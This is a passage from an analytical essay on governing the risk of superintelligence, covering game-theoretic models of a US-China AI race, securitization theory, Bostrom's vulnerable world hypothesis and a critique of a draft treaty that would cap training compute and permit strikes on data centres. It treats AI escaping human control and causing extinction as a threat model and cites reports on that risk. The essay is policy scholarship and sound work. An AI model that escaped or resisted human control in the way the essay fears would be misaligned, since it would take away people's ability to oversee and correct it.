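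Loi and colleagues themselves want "robust guardrails for the uncertain future", so sceptics can doubt the numbers and still back precautions that impose little burden. For a measure as burdensome as the ten-year pause, though, the size of the risk matters a great deal. The pause would be easier to justify if future generations were counted, and harder if the danger from whoever enforced it were counted too.

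## Whether the self-interest of states is enough

A ten-year pause would need the agreement of the American and Chinese governments, whose companies build the most capable AI. According to one objection, neither government has to care about humanity to agree. Extinction would kill every American and every Chinese citizen, so a president who cared only about Americans would already have enough reason to prevent it. On this view, a species-level interest is redundant because it leads to the same policies as the national interest.

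This is the strongest objection to premise 2, and it also threatens premise 4. A 10 percent chance of killing all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States comes to 34 million expected deaths, more than twenty times the number of Americans who have died in all the country's wars. The Cold War seems to support the objection too, since Washington and Moscow avoided nuclear war for four decades largely because each feared for its own cities.

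But two governments can both fear a disaster and still bring it about.

### Two states and a race

Suppose two states can each build superintelligence or hold back, and each cares only about its own citizens. If neither builds, each gets an outcome worth 100. Winning the race is worth 110, because the winner gets the medicine, the wealth and the power. Losing is worth 70, because the loser must live with a much stronger rival. A catastrophe kills everyone and is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if one state builds and 20 percent if both do. If both build and survive, each is equally likely to win.

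| | The other state holds back | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 100 | 59.5 |
| **Build** | 93.5 | 72 |

If only one state builds, it gets 0.85 × 110, and the one that holds back gets 0.85 × 70. If both build, each gets 0.8 × 90, where 90 is the average of the values for winning (110) and losing (70).

If each state trusts the other to hold back, both will, since holding back is then worth 100 to each and building only 93.5. In this case the objection is right that fear of death is enough and nobody has to mention humanity. But if each expects the other to build, both will build, since building is then worth 72 and holding back only 59.5. They then run a 20 percent risk of extinction that neither wanted.

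The trust has to be fairly strong. If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is the better choice when

100*q* + 59.5(1 − *q*) > 93.5*q* + 72(1 − *q*)

which means *q* has to be above about 66 percent. A government that puts the chance at 60 percent should build, even though it likes mutual restraint better than any other outcome.

If the prize for winning rises to 130, a state that builds alone gets 110.5, more than the 100 it would get if both held back. Trust then no longer helps, because each state does better by building, whatever the other does. Both build and get only 80 each. With the other numbers unchanged, mutual restraint fails once the prize passes about 118.

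A government's estimate of the risk matters as much as the prize. Even with the original prize of 110, a government that thinks building alone carries only a 5 percent risk expects 104.5 from it and will build. Safety research can therefore increase the overall risk. If it cut the risk to 5 percent for one builder and 10 percent for two, two states that had been holding back would both build, and the world would go from no risk to a 10 percent risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a formal model of an AI race in which spending on safety can similarly increase the danger, by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. In that model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

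One remedy is to require the winner to split the gains equally. In the version with the larger prize, each state would then get 100 if everyone survived. Building alone would be worth 85, less than the 100 from mutual restraint. If the other state was building, joining the race would be worth 80, less than the 85 from staying out. Each state would therefore do better to hold back whatever the other did. But a state that had just won the race would have a superintelligence and little reason to keep its promise to share.

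These numbers are invented, and they can't establish which situation the United States and China are in. They show that a state's reason to avoid extinction may fail to produce restraint, which is what premise 4 needs, but they don't answer the objection to premise 2. Two states that each lose 20 points by racing have a selfish reason to want an inspector with power over both of them, just as fishermen who dislike rules may still vote for a quota. So a weaker objection remains: states may need an authority above them, but they could set it up for purely national reasons.

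### The people whom the racers leave out

Even this weaker form fails if the racers expect to gain from the race. Suppose winning is worth 180, losing is worth 90, and each state is equally likely to win. If both build, there is a 20 percent chance that everyone dies, so each expects 0.8 × 135, or 108, which is more than the 100 from holding back. Two well-informed governments that trusted each other completely would then agree to race despite that risk.

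Other countries can't win this race. If they get 90 when the race goes well, the same as the loser, their people can expect 72 instead of 100. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion people between them, so nearly four in five people live elsewhere, and the average for the whole world falls from 100 to about 80. The national interest of the two racers and the interest of humanity therefore lead to opposite policies. A better treaty between the two wouldn't help, because they have no disagreement to resolve.

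A defender of the objection could answer that governments such as India's or Brazil's would oppose the race on behalf of their own citizens, and they would have good reason to, but they would have little power to stop it. According to the tribute *Nathan Sears*, the political scientist identified the United States, Russia and China as the states that can destroy humanity, and he thought that these three should therefore count as the great powers. Everyone else's survival depends partly on which risks those three are willing to take.

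Future people don't even have a weak government to speak for them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the bomb, argues that this lack of representation helps explain why nuclear weapons still exist. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, people alive today and their leaders get most of the benefit of nuclear deterrence, which is fewer major wars, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries, other species and later generations. Deterrence might therefore be a good selfish bet for each generation until one of them suffers a nuclear war.

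Suppose deterrence has a 0.5 percent chance of failing each year. A president with a four-year term faces a risk of about 2 percent, which she may well think smaller than the risk of trying to disarm. If every president makes the same reasonable decision, the risk over 500 years is about 92 percent.

Living people don't always press their own interest very hard either. The same summary cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, but most didn't name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed far off, and they thought they could do nothing about it. This evidence counts against the objection's assumption that a threat to everyone's life will move voters and politicians more or less automatically.

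Whether AI fits the pattern is less clear. Making AI safe may be a long and messy job, and success might not last, so the author doubts the common view that the worst is over once researchers make the first superintelligence safe. Each new model could then look safe enough by itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, but the top one blows up and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung that is.

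### Making humanity the thing to protect

If national interest leaves so many people out, perhaps governments should count humanity itself among the things that security policy protects. Scholars of international relations explain such changes with the theory of securitization. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) describes how somebody with influence, such as a president, tries to justify exceptional measures by telling an audience that a danger threatens the survival of a *referent object*, the thing to be protected. If the audience accepts this, she can take steps that ordinary politics would not allow.

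Securitization theory is about persuasion, so a successful securitization doesn't prove that the danger is real or large. Terrorists killed about 3,000 people in the United States in 2001. Road accidents kill more than ten times as many there every year, but only the terrorism led to two wars and a vast expansion of surveillance.

In securitisation theory, the thing said to be under threat, called the referent object, is usually a state. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) uses the word "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to establish a threat on a larger scale, which can include appeals on behalf of all humanity. The theory's founders had expected such attempts to be rare. States easily come to see each other as threats, but someone who warns that humanity is in danger has trouble finding an audience, because the governments that could act on the warning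 answer to their own citizens.

Sears wanted security policy to make the change anyway. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a framework for dangers that people themselves have created and that could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He compared it with two older frameworks. In outline, they differ like this:

| Framework | What to protect | Typical danger | Typical response |
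|---|---|---|---|
| National security | the state | attack by another state | armed forces, alliances, deterrence |
| Human security | individual people | hunger, disease, violence | aid, development, human rights |
| Existential security | humankind | nuclear war, uncontrolled AI | restraint shared by the great powers |

Human security includes foreigners, but it protects individuals from hunger or violence and isn't designed for a danger that could kill everyone at once. Sears thought national security could even increase the danger. A state that feels threatened may build more nuclear weapons, which might deter an invasion but would make a nuclear war deadlier for everyone, including its own people.

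In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, Sears used the term "survival interdependence" for the condition in which no state can now survive by its own efforts alone. The redundancy objection relies mainly on the same idea, that if states live or die together, protecting humanity is part of protecting the nation. Sears and the objectors agree on the facts but disagree about whether governments, which are used to treating rivals as the danger, will act on them.

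Changing the referent object might also do less than he hoped. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question his assumption that the logic of security stays the same at any scale. The concept developed around sovereign states, enemies and emergencies, and people who apply it to the planet may keep thinking in those terms. Hobson and Corry ask whether national security is really obsolete for these dangers or whether "we only wish it to be so". They also worry that "humanity" can disguise the interests of the powerful.

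### Why the great powers failed to act

Sears tested his suspicion about governments in a doctoral dissertation, which he finished shortly before his death in 2023. According to *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the dissertation is about why states keep failing to take extraordinary action to protect humankind. He studied the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the making of the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72), and AI from 2014 onwards.

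In each case he found two competing stories. In one, the technology threatens humanity and all states need to restrain themselves. In the other, a rival threatens the nation, which has to get the technology first. No world body has the authority to act for humanity's security, so the outcome depends on which story the great powers believe. They may agree on serious measures if they believe the first, but if they believe the second, they fear each other more than the technology.

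He thought three conditions influenced which story won: how stable the balance of power was, how strong each story's backers were at home and what they stood to gain, and what political leaders believed about the threat.

The atomic case fits this account well. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, and its envoy, Bernard Baruch, told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". But the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, President Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, states had built armies and alliances around the weapons, which made them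 very hard to give up.

The Biological Weapons Convention went better, since the great powers agreed to ban a whole class of weapons. But it had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme after signing it. Its partial success may also owe less to the story about humanity than to the fact that a country with hydrogen bombs gains little from anthrax. In terms of the two-state example, the prize was small, so states gave up little by holding back.

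Sears's explanation has a weakness. Leaders may compete because of the story they tell themselves about rivals, or they may tell the story because the prize is large and they have already decided to compete. Three cases are too few to tell which is true, and the third, AI, isn't over. Critics have also complained that he defines failure partly by whether the danger remains, which makes it less surprising that his failed cases turned out badly. Still, the atomic case is evidence against the redundancy objection, because leaders who had strong selfish reasons to prevent a nuclear arms race started one anyway.

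Another explanation puts less weight on rivalry. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, a study of the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–92, finds that policymakers tend to "eternalize" such dangers, or come to see them as something humanity can live with indefinitely. People who call for action on humanity's behalf often end up attacking the system of sovereign states, and officials within that system find it easier to believe that the danger is manageable. If this is right, friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing wouldn't be enough, because officials could still persuade themselves that a race to superintelligence was under control.

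### Selling humanity's survival as a national interest

Lewis Jones wants states to put humanity's survival first, but he concludes from the nuclear case that they will do so only if they see it as a matter of their own national security. Any government could make this argument, because a nuclear winter would destroy states along with everything else.

Nuclear powers don't already think this way, he argues, because states want to preserve their self-image as well as their territory. A country that has been a nuclear power for decades comes to see the weapons as part of its identity, so giving them up feels like a loss even where it would make people safer. He proposes "common security", in which rivals seek safety together instead of from each other.

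His point about persuasion is convincing. A negotiator who asks a president to sacrifice American interests for the species will fail, and she doesn't need to ask, because in most versions of the two-state example restraint serves both. His explanation may also apply to AI, since a government that has promised its voters victory in an AI race would find it humiliating to stop. But a case for restraint that rests entirely on national interest holds only while restraint serves that interest. If an adviser showed the president that the race was worth 108 to her country and restraint only 100, she would have no reason left to hold back, even though the other four-fifths of humanity would still have a reason to want restraint.

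### Superintelligence as a contest with China

The best-known attempt to make superintelligence a matter of national security is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that "the United States must win", and that he worried most that China might steal a nearly superintelligent model. He argued that a large lead would give America time to make the technology safe, perhaps by spending an extra six months on safety research at the critical moment.

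A critic who drew on Sears objected that Aschenbrenner's essay turns a threat to humanity into a contest with China. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one was clearly about the danger from AI, and three described the race with China. These counts are weak evidence, since an author could mention humanity on every page and still recommend a race. The critic's better points are that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause almost without argument, and that a government in a race for survival would find it hard to stop and use its lead for safety. The Manhattan Project, for example, continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

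In terms of the two-state example, Aschenbrenner assumes that China will build. If he is right, the United States does best to build too. But once Washington acts on the assumption, Beijing has good reason to build, and the assumption comes true even if it was false at first. Some readers who accepted this criticism still sided with him because they thought national security officials might be the only people in Washington with enough influence to get any safety measures adopted.

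Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer some evidence about what tends to accompany each kind of language. They coded 25 American texts from government, scientific organisations and the press, including Aschenbrenner's essay, and counted how often pairs of themes appeared together:

| | With "regulation" | With "militarization" |
|---|---|---|
| "Adversary" | 1 | 18 |
| "Catastrophic" | 19 | 0 |

In these texts, writers discussed the military when they worried about an adversary and regulation when they worried about a catastrophe. Twenty-five texts from one country can't show that this pattern holds generally, and an author who already wants regulation may choose to write about catastrophe. The government texts were also divided. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mostly used the calmer language of managing risks, although it too treated national security as something to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and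 Bas Graells recommend this language because they think it makes lasting cooperation easier than naming an enemy does.

Companies can use the language of national security for their own purposes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that AI companies thoroughly adopted this framing in their responses to the US government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's economic and national security interests. The article warns that when policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". A safety test that delays a product by three months then seems to help the enemy.

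National self-interest can also lead states to restrain one another through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. No state would rush to build superintelligence, because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

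If sabotage worked as a deterrent, it would be the best evidence yet for the redundancy objection, because rivals who cared nothing for each other would keep each other from building. In one version of the example, winning is worth 130 and restraint collapses. Suppose we add sabotage to that version, and it stops a lone builder before there is any danger, leaving it with 90 instead of 100 because of the cost of the ruined project. Building alone then has a lower expected value than not building if sabotage succeeds more than about 51 percent of the time.

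States may be able to deter each other by threatening sabotage while superintelligence needs enormous data centres that satellites can see. This gets harder if better methods shrink the project until a state can hide it. The threat is also dangerous, since a nuclear power may retaliate if its data centres are bombed. Lewis Jones cites a war game of a US–China conflict over Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. And because a state would sabotage its rival mainly to avoid being dominated, it might leave alone a project that it considered too far behind to win, even if that project was careless enough to kill everyone.

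### What Beijing and Washington said in late 2026

Chinese officials were by then discussing the danger from AI itself. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reported in September that Anthropic researchers' warnings about extinction had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that the government's AI safety framework warned that AI might show a self-accelerating trend. Thorbecke argued that both countries should slow down and give their companies and researchers direct channels for sharing safety information.

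In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. In Sears's terms, the journal had made humanity the referent object and AI the threat, without relying on a foreign enemy. But the essay didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were talking openly about AI that improves itself, and Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

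A few days after the essay appeared, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that the Chinese record of the meeting was short and added little detail.

The two governments may also mean different things by AI safety. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares how the United States, the European Union and China write about AI. It finds that they share words such as "safety" and "risk" but build very different rules around them, and it attributes failures of coordination more to a lack of agreement on what is being governed than to a clash of values. That is plausible for a broad treaty on everything AI does. This lack of agreement seems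 less of an obstacle to a narrow treaty, since Washington and Moscow agreed on numbers of missiles while disagreeing about much else.

Public praise for guardrails is weak evidence that either side will hold back. In the two-state example, a state that secretly plans to build also wants its rival to show restraint, because building alone is worth 93.5 to it and a race only 72. It would praise guardrails as readily as a state that meant to keep them. Washington and Beijing would each learn more from the other's offer to let foreign inspectors into a data centre than from another *Qiushi* essay or American press conference.

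## What powers a threat to humanity can justify

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a 2023 statement in which hundreds of prominent people called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". A person can agree with this statement and still deny that anyone may search a laboratory, seize a company's chips or bomb a foreign data centre. When governments gave priority to Covid-19, they paid for vaccines. Many also ordered people to stay at home, which needed further justification because it took away a freedom that people normally have a right to.

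The same goes for AI. One conclusion is that the danger deserves money and political effort ahead of most other things. Under Premise 5, someone may also override people's rights, or a country's sovereignty, to stop it. People can easily move from the first claim to the second because "a threat to human survival" sounds like a reason for almost anything, which is also why securitization works.

### When rights give way

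Most people think that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better result, as when a surgeon kills one patient to save five. Philosophers call this view deontology. *Threshold deontology* adds that rights hold only until the stakes pass a certain level. A threshold deontologist would condemn the surgeon but would allow killing one innocent person if that were the only way to save a million.

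Plenty of real distinctions have blurred edges, so it isn't a serious problem that nobody can explain why a million lives would be enough and 999,999 would not, though critics call any threshold arbitrary for this reason. Uncertainty is a worse problem. Suppose killing one innocent person is permissible only when at least a million lives are at stake. Extinction would easily meet that threshold, but nobody knows that a superintelligence would kill everyone. If we multiply the chance by the number of people, a 10 percent risk to 8.2 billion people counts as 820 million deaths and meets the threshold too, but so does a risk of 1 in 8,000. If we also count the 10^17 future lives in Kent's rough estimate, one chance in 100 billion is enough. A right that gives way to one chance in 100 billion protects nobody, so the rule also needs a minimum probability, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

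She should also consider how much the act would reduce the risk, which may be much less than the whole risk. If the risk is 10 percent, but bombing one data centre would only delay the work and cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, the bombing would save 820,000 lives in expectation, which is below her threshold.

Rights differ in strength. A company's right to run a large cluster of chips without telling anyone is far weaker than a night watchman's right not to die in an air raid, so a danger could be great enough to override the company's right but not the watchman's.

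### Emergencies that do not end

The political philosopher Michael Walzer worked out the best-known version of this idea for war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he asked whether Britain could ever have been right to bomb German cities to kill civilians. He thought it might have been, for a short time. In 1940 and 1941 a Nazi victory looked close and would have been an extraordinary catastrophe, and Britain had no other way to strike at Germany. Walzer called this a "supreme emergency". By 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and this justification no longer applied, but the bombing continued until 1945, and most of its victims died in those later years.

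A superintelligence that killed everyone would be at least as bad as Walzer's test requires, but it is much less clear that the danger is close. British ministers could count German divisions across the Channel, while a minister today has to choose between experts who disagree about whether the danger exists. Walzer's emergency also lasted a year or two, and a halt to AI might last for decades. He saw this difficulty with nuclear weapons, which he thought had made the emergency permanent. He reluctantly accepted deterrence, but held that governments had a duty to look for a way out of it.

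With AI there is also no enemy who can surrender, so nobody can say when the emergency is over. But the lack of an enemy makes action easier to justify in one way. Most of the German civilians killed by British bombs threatened no one, whereas an AI developer who risks everyone's life is creating the danger herself. Police can stop a drunk driver and governments can license a dangerous factory without an emergency, and much of what advocates want for AI, such as inspections and safety rules, is just as ordinary. They need something like Walzer's argument only when they propose to harm bystanders, such as people who live next to a data centre or who would die if its owner struck back.

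### The black ball

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would follow if the danger were permanent. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck more than care, and people cannot uninvent a technology.

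The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines a history in which this idea let anyone make a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could confiscate glass, but among billions of people, a few would still want to blow up a city. In the version he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials.

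Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests are involved. And people's motives vary widely, with many acting from self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, about 1.2 billion today, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

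He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

| Type | Example | Who brings about the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few people who want destruction |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that would be safe for the attacker | A powerful state with a strong reason to act |
| 2b | Much worse global warming | Everyone, a little at a time |
| 0 | A physics experiment that goes wrong | Well-coordinated people who misjudge the risk |

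A race to superintelligence looks most like type 2a. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait.

The world could protect itself by restricting technology, by changing people's motives, by policing that catches almost every dangerous act before it happens, or by effective global governance. Bostrom sees limited promise in the first two, partly because he counts a halt to all technological progress as an existential catastrophe. He concludes that a *general* ability to survive black balls would require far stronger policing and global governance, and that type 1 black balls would also require real-time surveillance of everyone worldwide.

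People who cite this argument sometimes forget that it is conditional on the hypothesis being true. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance. Even if the hypothesis is true, superintelligence may not require surveillance of everyone in their homes. As long as building a superintelligence takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors need to watch only a few hundred buildings. If a clever student could build one on a laptop, the problem would change from type 2a to type 1, and Bostrom's more frightening remedy would become relevant.

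### The cure that cannot be undone

A world authority able to see everything and stop anyone could become a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Bostrom cannot dismiss this objection, because he counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

He replies that people who distrust surveillance would presumably still accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, just as people who value their country's independence might prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. He also accepts that building such a surveillance system risks totalitarian rule even if its builders mean well, and he suggests safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use it. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis settles whether the world should build one.

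The first part is convincing, but the argument depends largely on the words "truly necessary", and no government will ever know enough to be sure that they apply. It will have to compare one uncertain catastrophe with another, and the result depends heavily on how long the powers last. To take invented figures, suppose that strong powers would cut the risk of extinction from 10 percent to 4 percent, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as extinction. The powers are then worth having only if they add less than 6 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If they have a 0.1 percent chance of turning into a permanent tyranny each year, they reach that limit after about 62 years. At 0.5 percent a year, they reach it after about 12. A power that would be reasonable for ten years may therefore be reckless if it lasts a century.

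Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban on superintelligence would require less government power than critics claim. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they write that banning one more technology would no more bring totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did, and that a ban today would not need to be very invasive because the most advanced AI takes so many specialised chips and so much electricity. Both points are fair as long as the ban stays that narrow. A full draft of a ban makes it easier to judge how narrow it could stay.

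### A treaty to stop the training

The authors of the 2025 draft agreement work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. They start from the amount of computing used in training:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
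| Training above 10^24 | Banned, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of older models above 10^23 | Banned |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

The ban would begin at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of the level at which the American state laws start to apply. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit of sixteen would affect hardly any hobbyists. A group that secretly ran sixteen would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

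Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors could then monitor the chips' use through cameras, power readings or devices on the chips themselves. Companies could keep owning their data centres and running existing AI services. Where inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to train it outside monitored buildings, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Where this research is prohibited, the restriction also covers publishing, teaching and funding it. Officials would interview researchers who used to work in these fields and track their jobs. The drafters call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think limits on computing would fail on their own.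 They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, one H100 chip could do in about five hours what now takes sixteen of them two years, and enforcing the treaty would require policing ordinary computers.

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. (Whether two states may decide for everybody else is a separate question.)

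Enforcement begins with a complaint, which the government suspected of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge and five days to answer. The council can then order closer monitoring, take away hardware, or call for sanctions. If these fail, any member state may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These actions must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. The attacker has to explain its reasons publicly, stop when the threat ends, and not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate on the target's behalf or treat the attack as aggression.

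These terms apply to countries that never joined and to countries that leave. A country can withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

Under the draft's definitions, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Suppose a country outside the treaty trains a large model to forecast the weather and passes the 10^24 limit. It would be presumed to have the aim that permits a strike, and it could not rebut that presumption by proving its real purpose. The attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

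The drafters acknowledge the loss of useful AI and the risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit that America would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer.

### Six tests

Judges who review emergency laws ask much the same questions as philosophers of war. Both ask whether a power is necessary and would work, whether the harm it does is in proportion to the harm it prevents, whether something milder would be enough, when the power ends, and who, other than the people using it, checks it. The draft's text is enough to answer the last two questions, but the others depend at least partly on facts that experts still dispute.

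The case for necessity is that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it, and that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce something dangerous, so waiting for a clear warning might mean waiting too long. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that the plausibility of AI escaping human control "remains highly contested", and that many bold claims had little support. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious, which the drafters' argument doesn't need. The review covers only papers indexed by September 2024 and leaves out the books and blogs where much of this debate takes place. It is good evidence that the academic literature is weak, but much weaker evidence that the danger is small.

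The two sides seem at first to contradict each other on whether a ban would work. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They say the techniques are well known and rivals can match the leading models within months. The drafters reply, in effect, that chips are the bottleneck. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

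I think both are largely right, because they are talking about different things. The drafters concede that once a developer has released a model, anyone can copy it and no treaty can recall the copies. But training a more powerful model still takes thousands of chips. The draft would therefore do little against criminals using today's AI, but it could do much more to delay superintelligence, unless someone finds a way to train it with far less hardware. The drafters believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, and that it gets weaker with every year of delay.

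Whether a halt is proportionate depends on what people would lose. If superintelligence would save one in ten of the 68 million people who die each year, a 30-year halt would mean about 204 million more deaths, equal to 2.5 percent of the people now alive. If we count only people now alive, the halt would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points, and by more still to offset the danger of war and tyranny. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent could accept such a halt, but someone who puts it at 1 percent could not.

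The drafters respond to the worry about tyranny by arguing that the present course is worse. If a company did build a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply because it compares the treaty with what would otherwise happen, rather than with a world free of danger. But it supports monitoring chips better than it supports the power to strike, where the main worry is war. The drafters' examples of force are the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iran. Neither country had a nuclear weapon. North Korea did, and it faced sanctions, which failed. A strike that is proportionate against a small state could be disproportionate against a nuclear-armed one, however dangerous its data centre.

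Parts of the draft do well on the test of least restriction because they spare small projects, existing services and specialised work such as drug discovery. The rest can be judged by Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks of an "extraordinary" power: it restricts people before any harm has happened, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government. The draft plainly has the first mark. The second fits it badly, because a developer who loses control of a superintelligence is directly responsible, unlike one whose chatbot helps a terrorist. The third depends on how countries join. A parliament could ratify the treaty in the normal way, but the council could later amend it for every member without asking again.

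Kapoor and Narayanan also ask people who want such powers to say where they would stop. The draft sets exact numerical limits, which most proposals don't, but the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately for 30 days, and the council could make the change permanent. The research rules are the hardest part to defend as the mildest option, because "research that would materially advance toward ASI" has no numerical limit.

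The agreement has no time limit, and the paper offers only examples of what might justify ending it, such as a field of safety research with years of success behind it. Members would review the treaty every three years, but changing it takes consensus on the council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place forever. If the treaty instead expired unless both agreed to renew it, either could end it by refusing. It might be better to keep the ban on large training runs open-ended but have the powers over research and the use of force expire unless members renew them, since abuse of those powers would do the most damage.

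The draft does worst on independent review. The council that judges whether each strike was justified is made up of the two states most likely to carry one out. Surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, so the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Guizhou. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own spies to investigate the other. But if American spies found a secret Chinese project and China blocked any ruling, the United States would decide for itself whether to attack. The draft should include a panel of judges or scientists from other countries, which could at least publish a finding that neither power could veto.

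### Making the world harder to break

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In November 2026 they founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani to work on it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe AI as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI does, and that this will determine how fast its effects are felt. They want many defences against AI's risks, including but not limited to making the models themselves safe, and call resilience the most neglected.

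Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as protect them. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but patients will still wait years for the trials. They ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas some people conclude from the delay that AI will change little.

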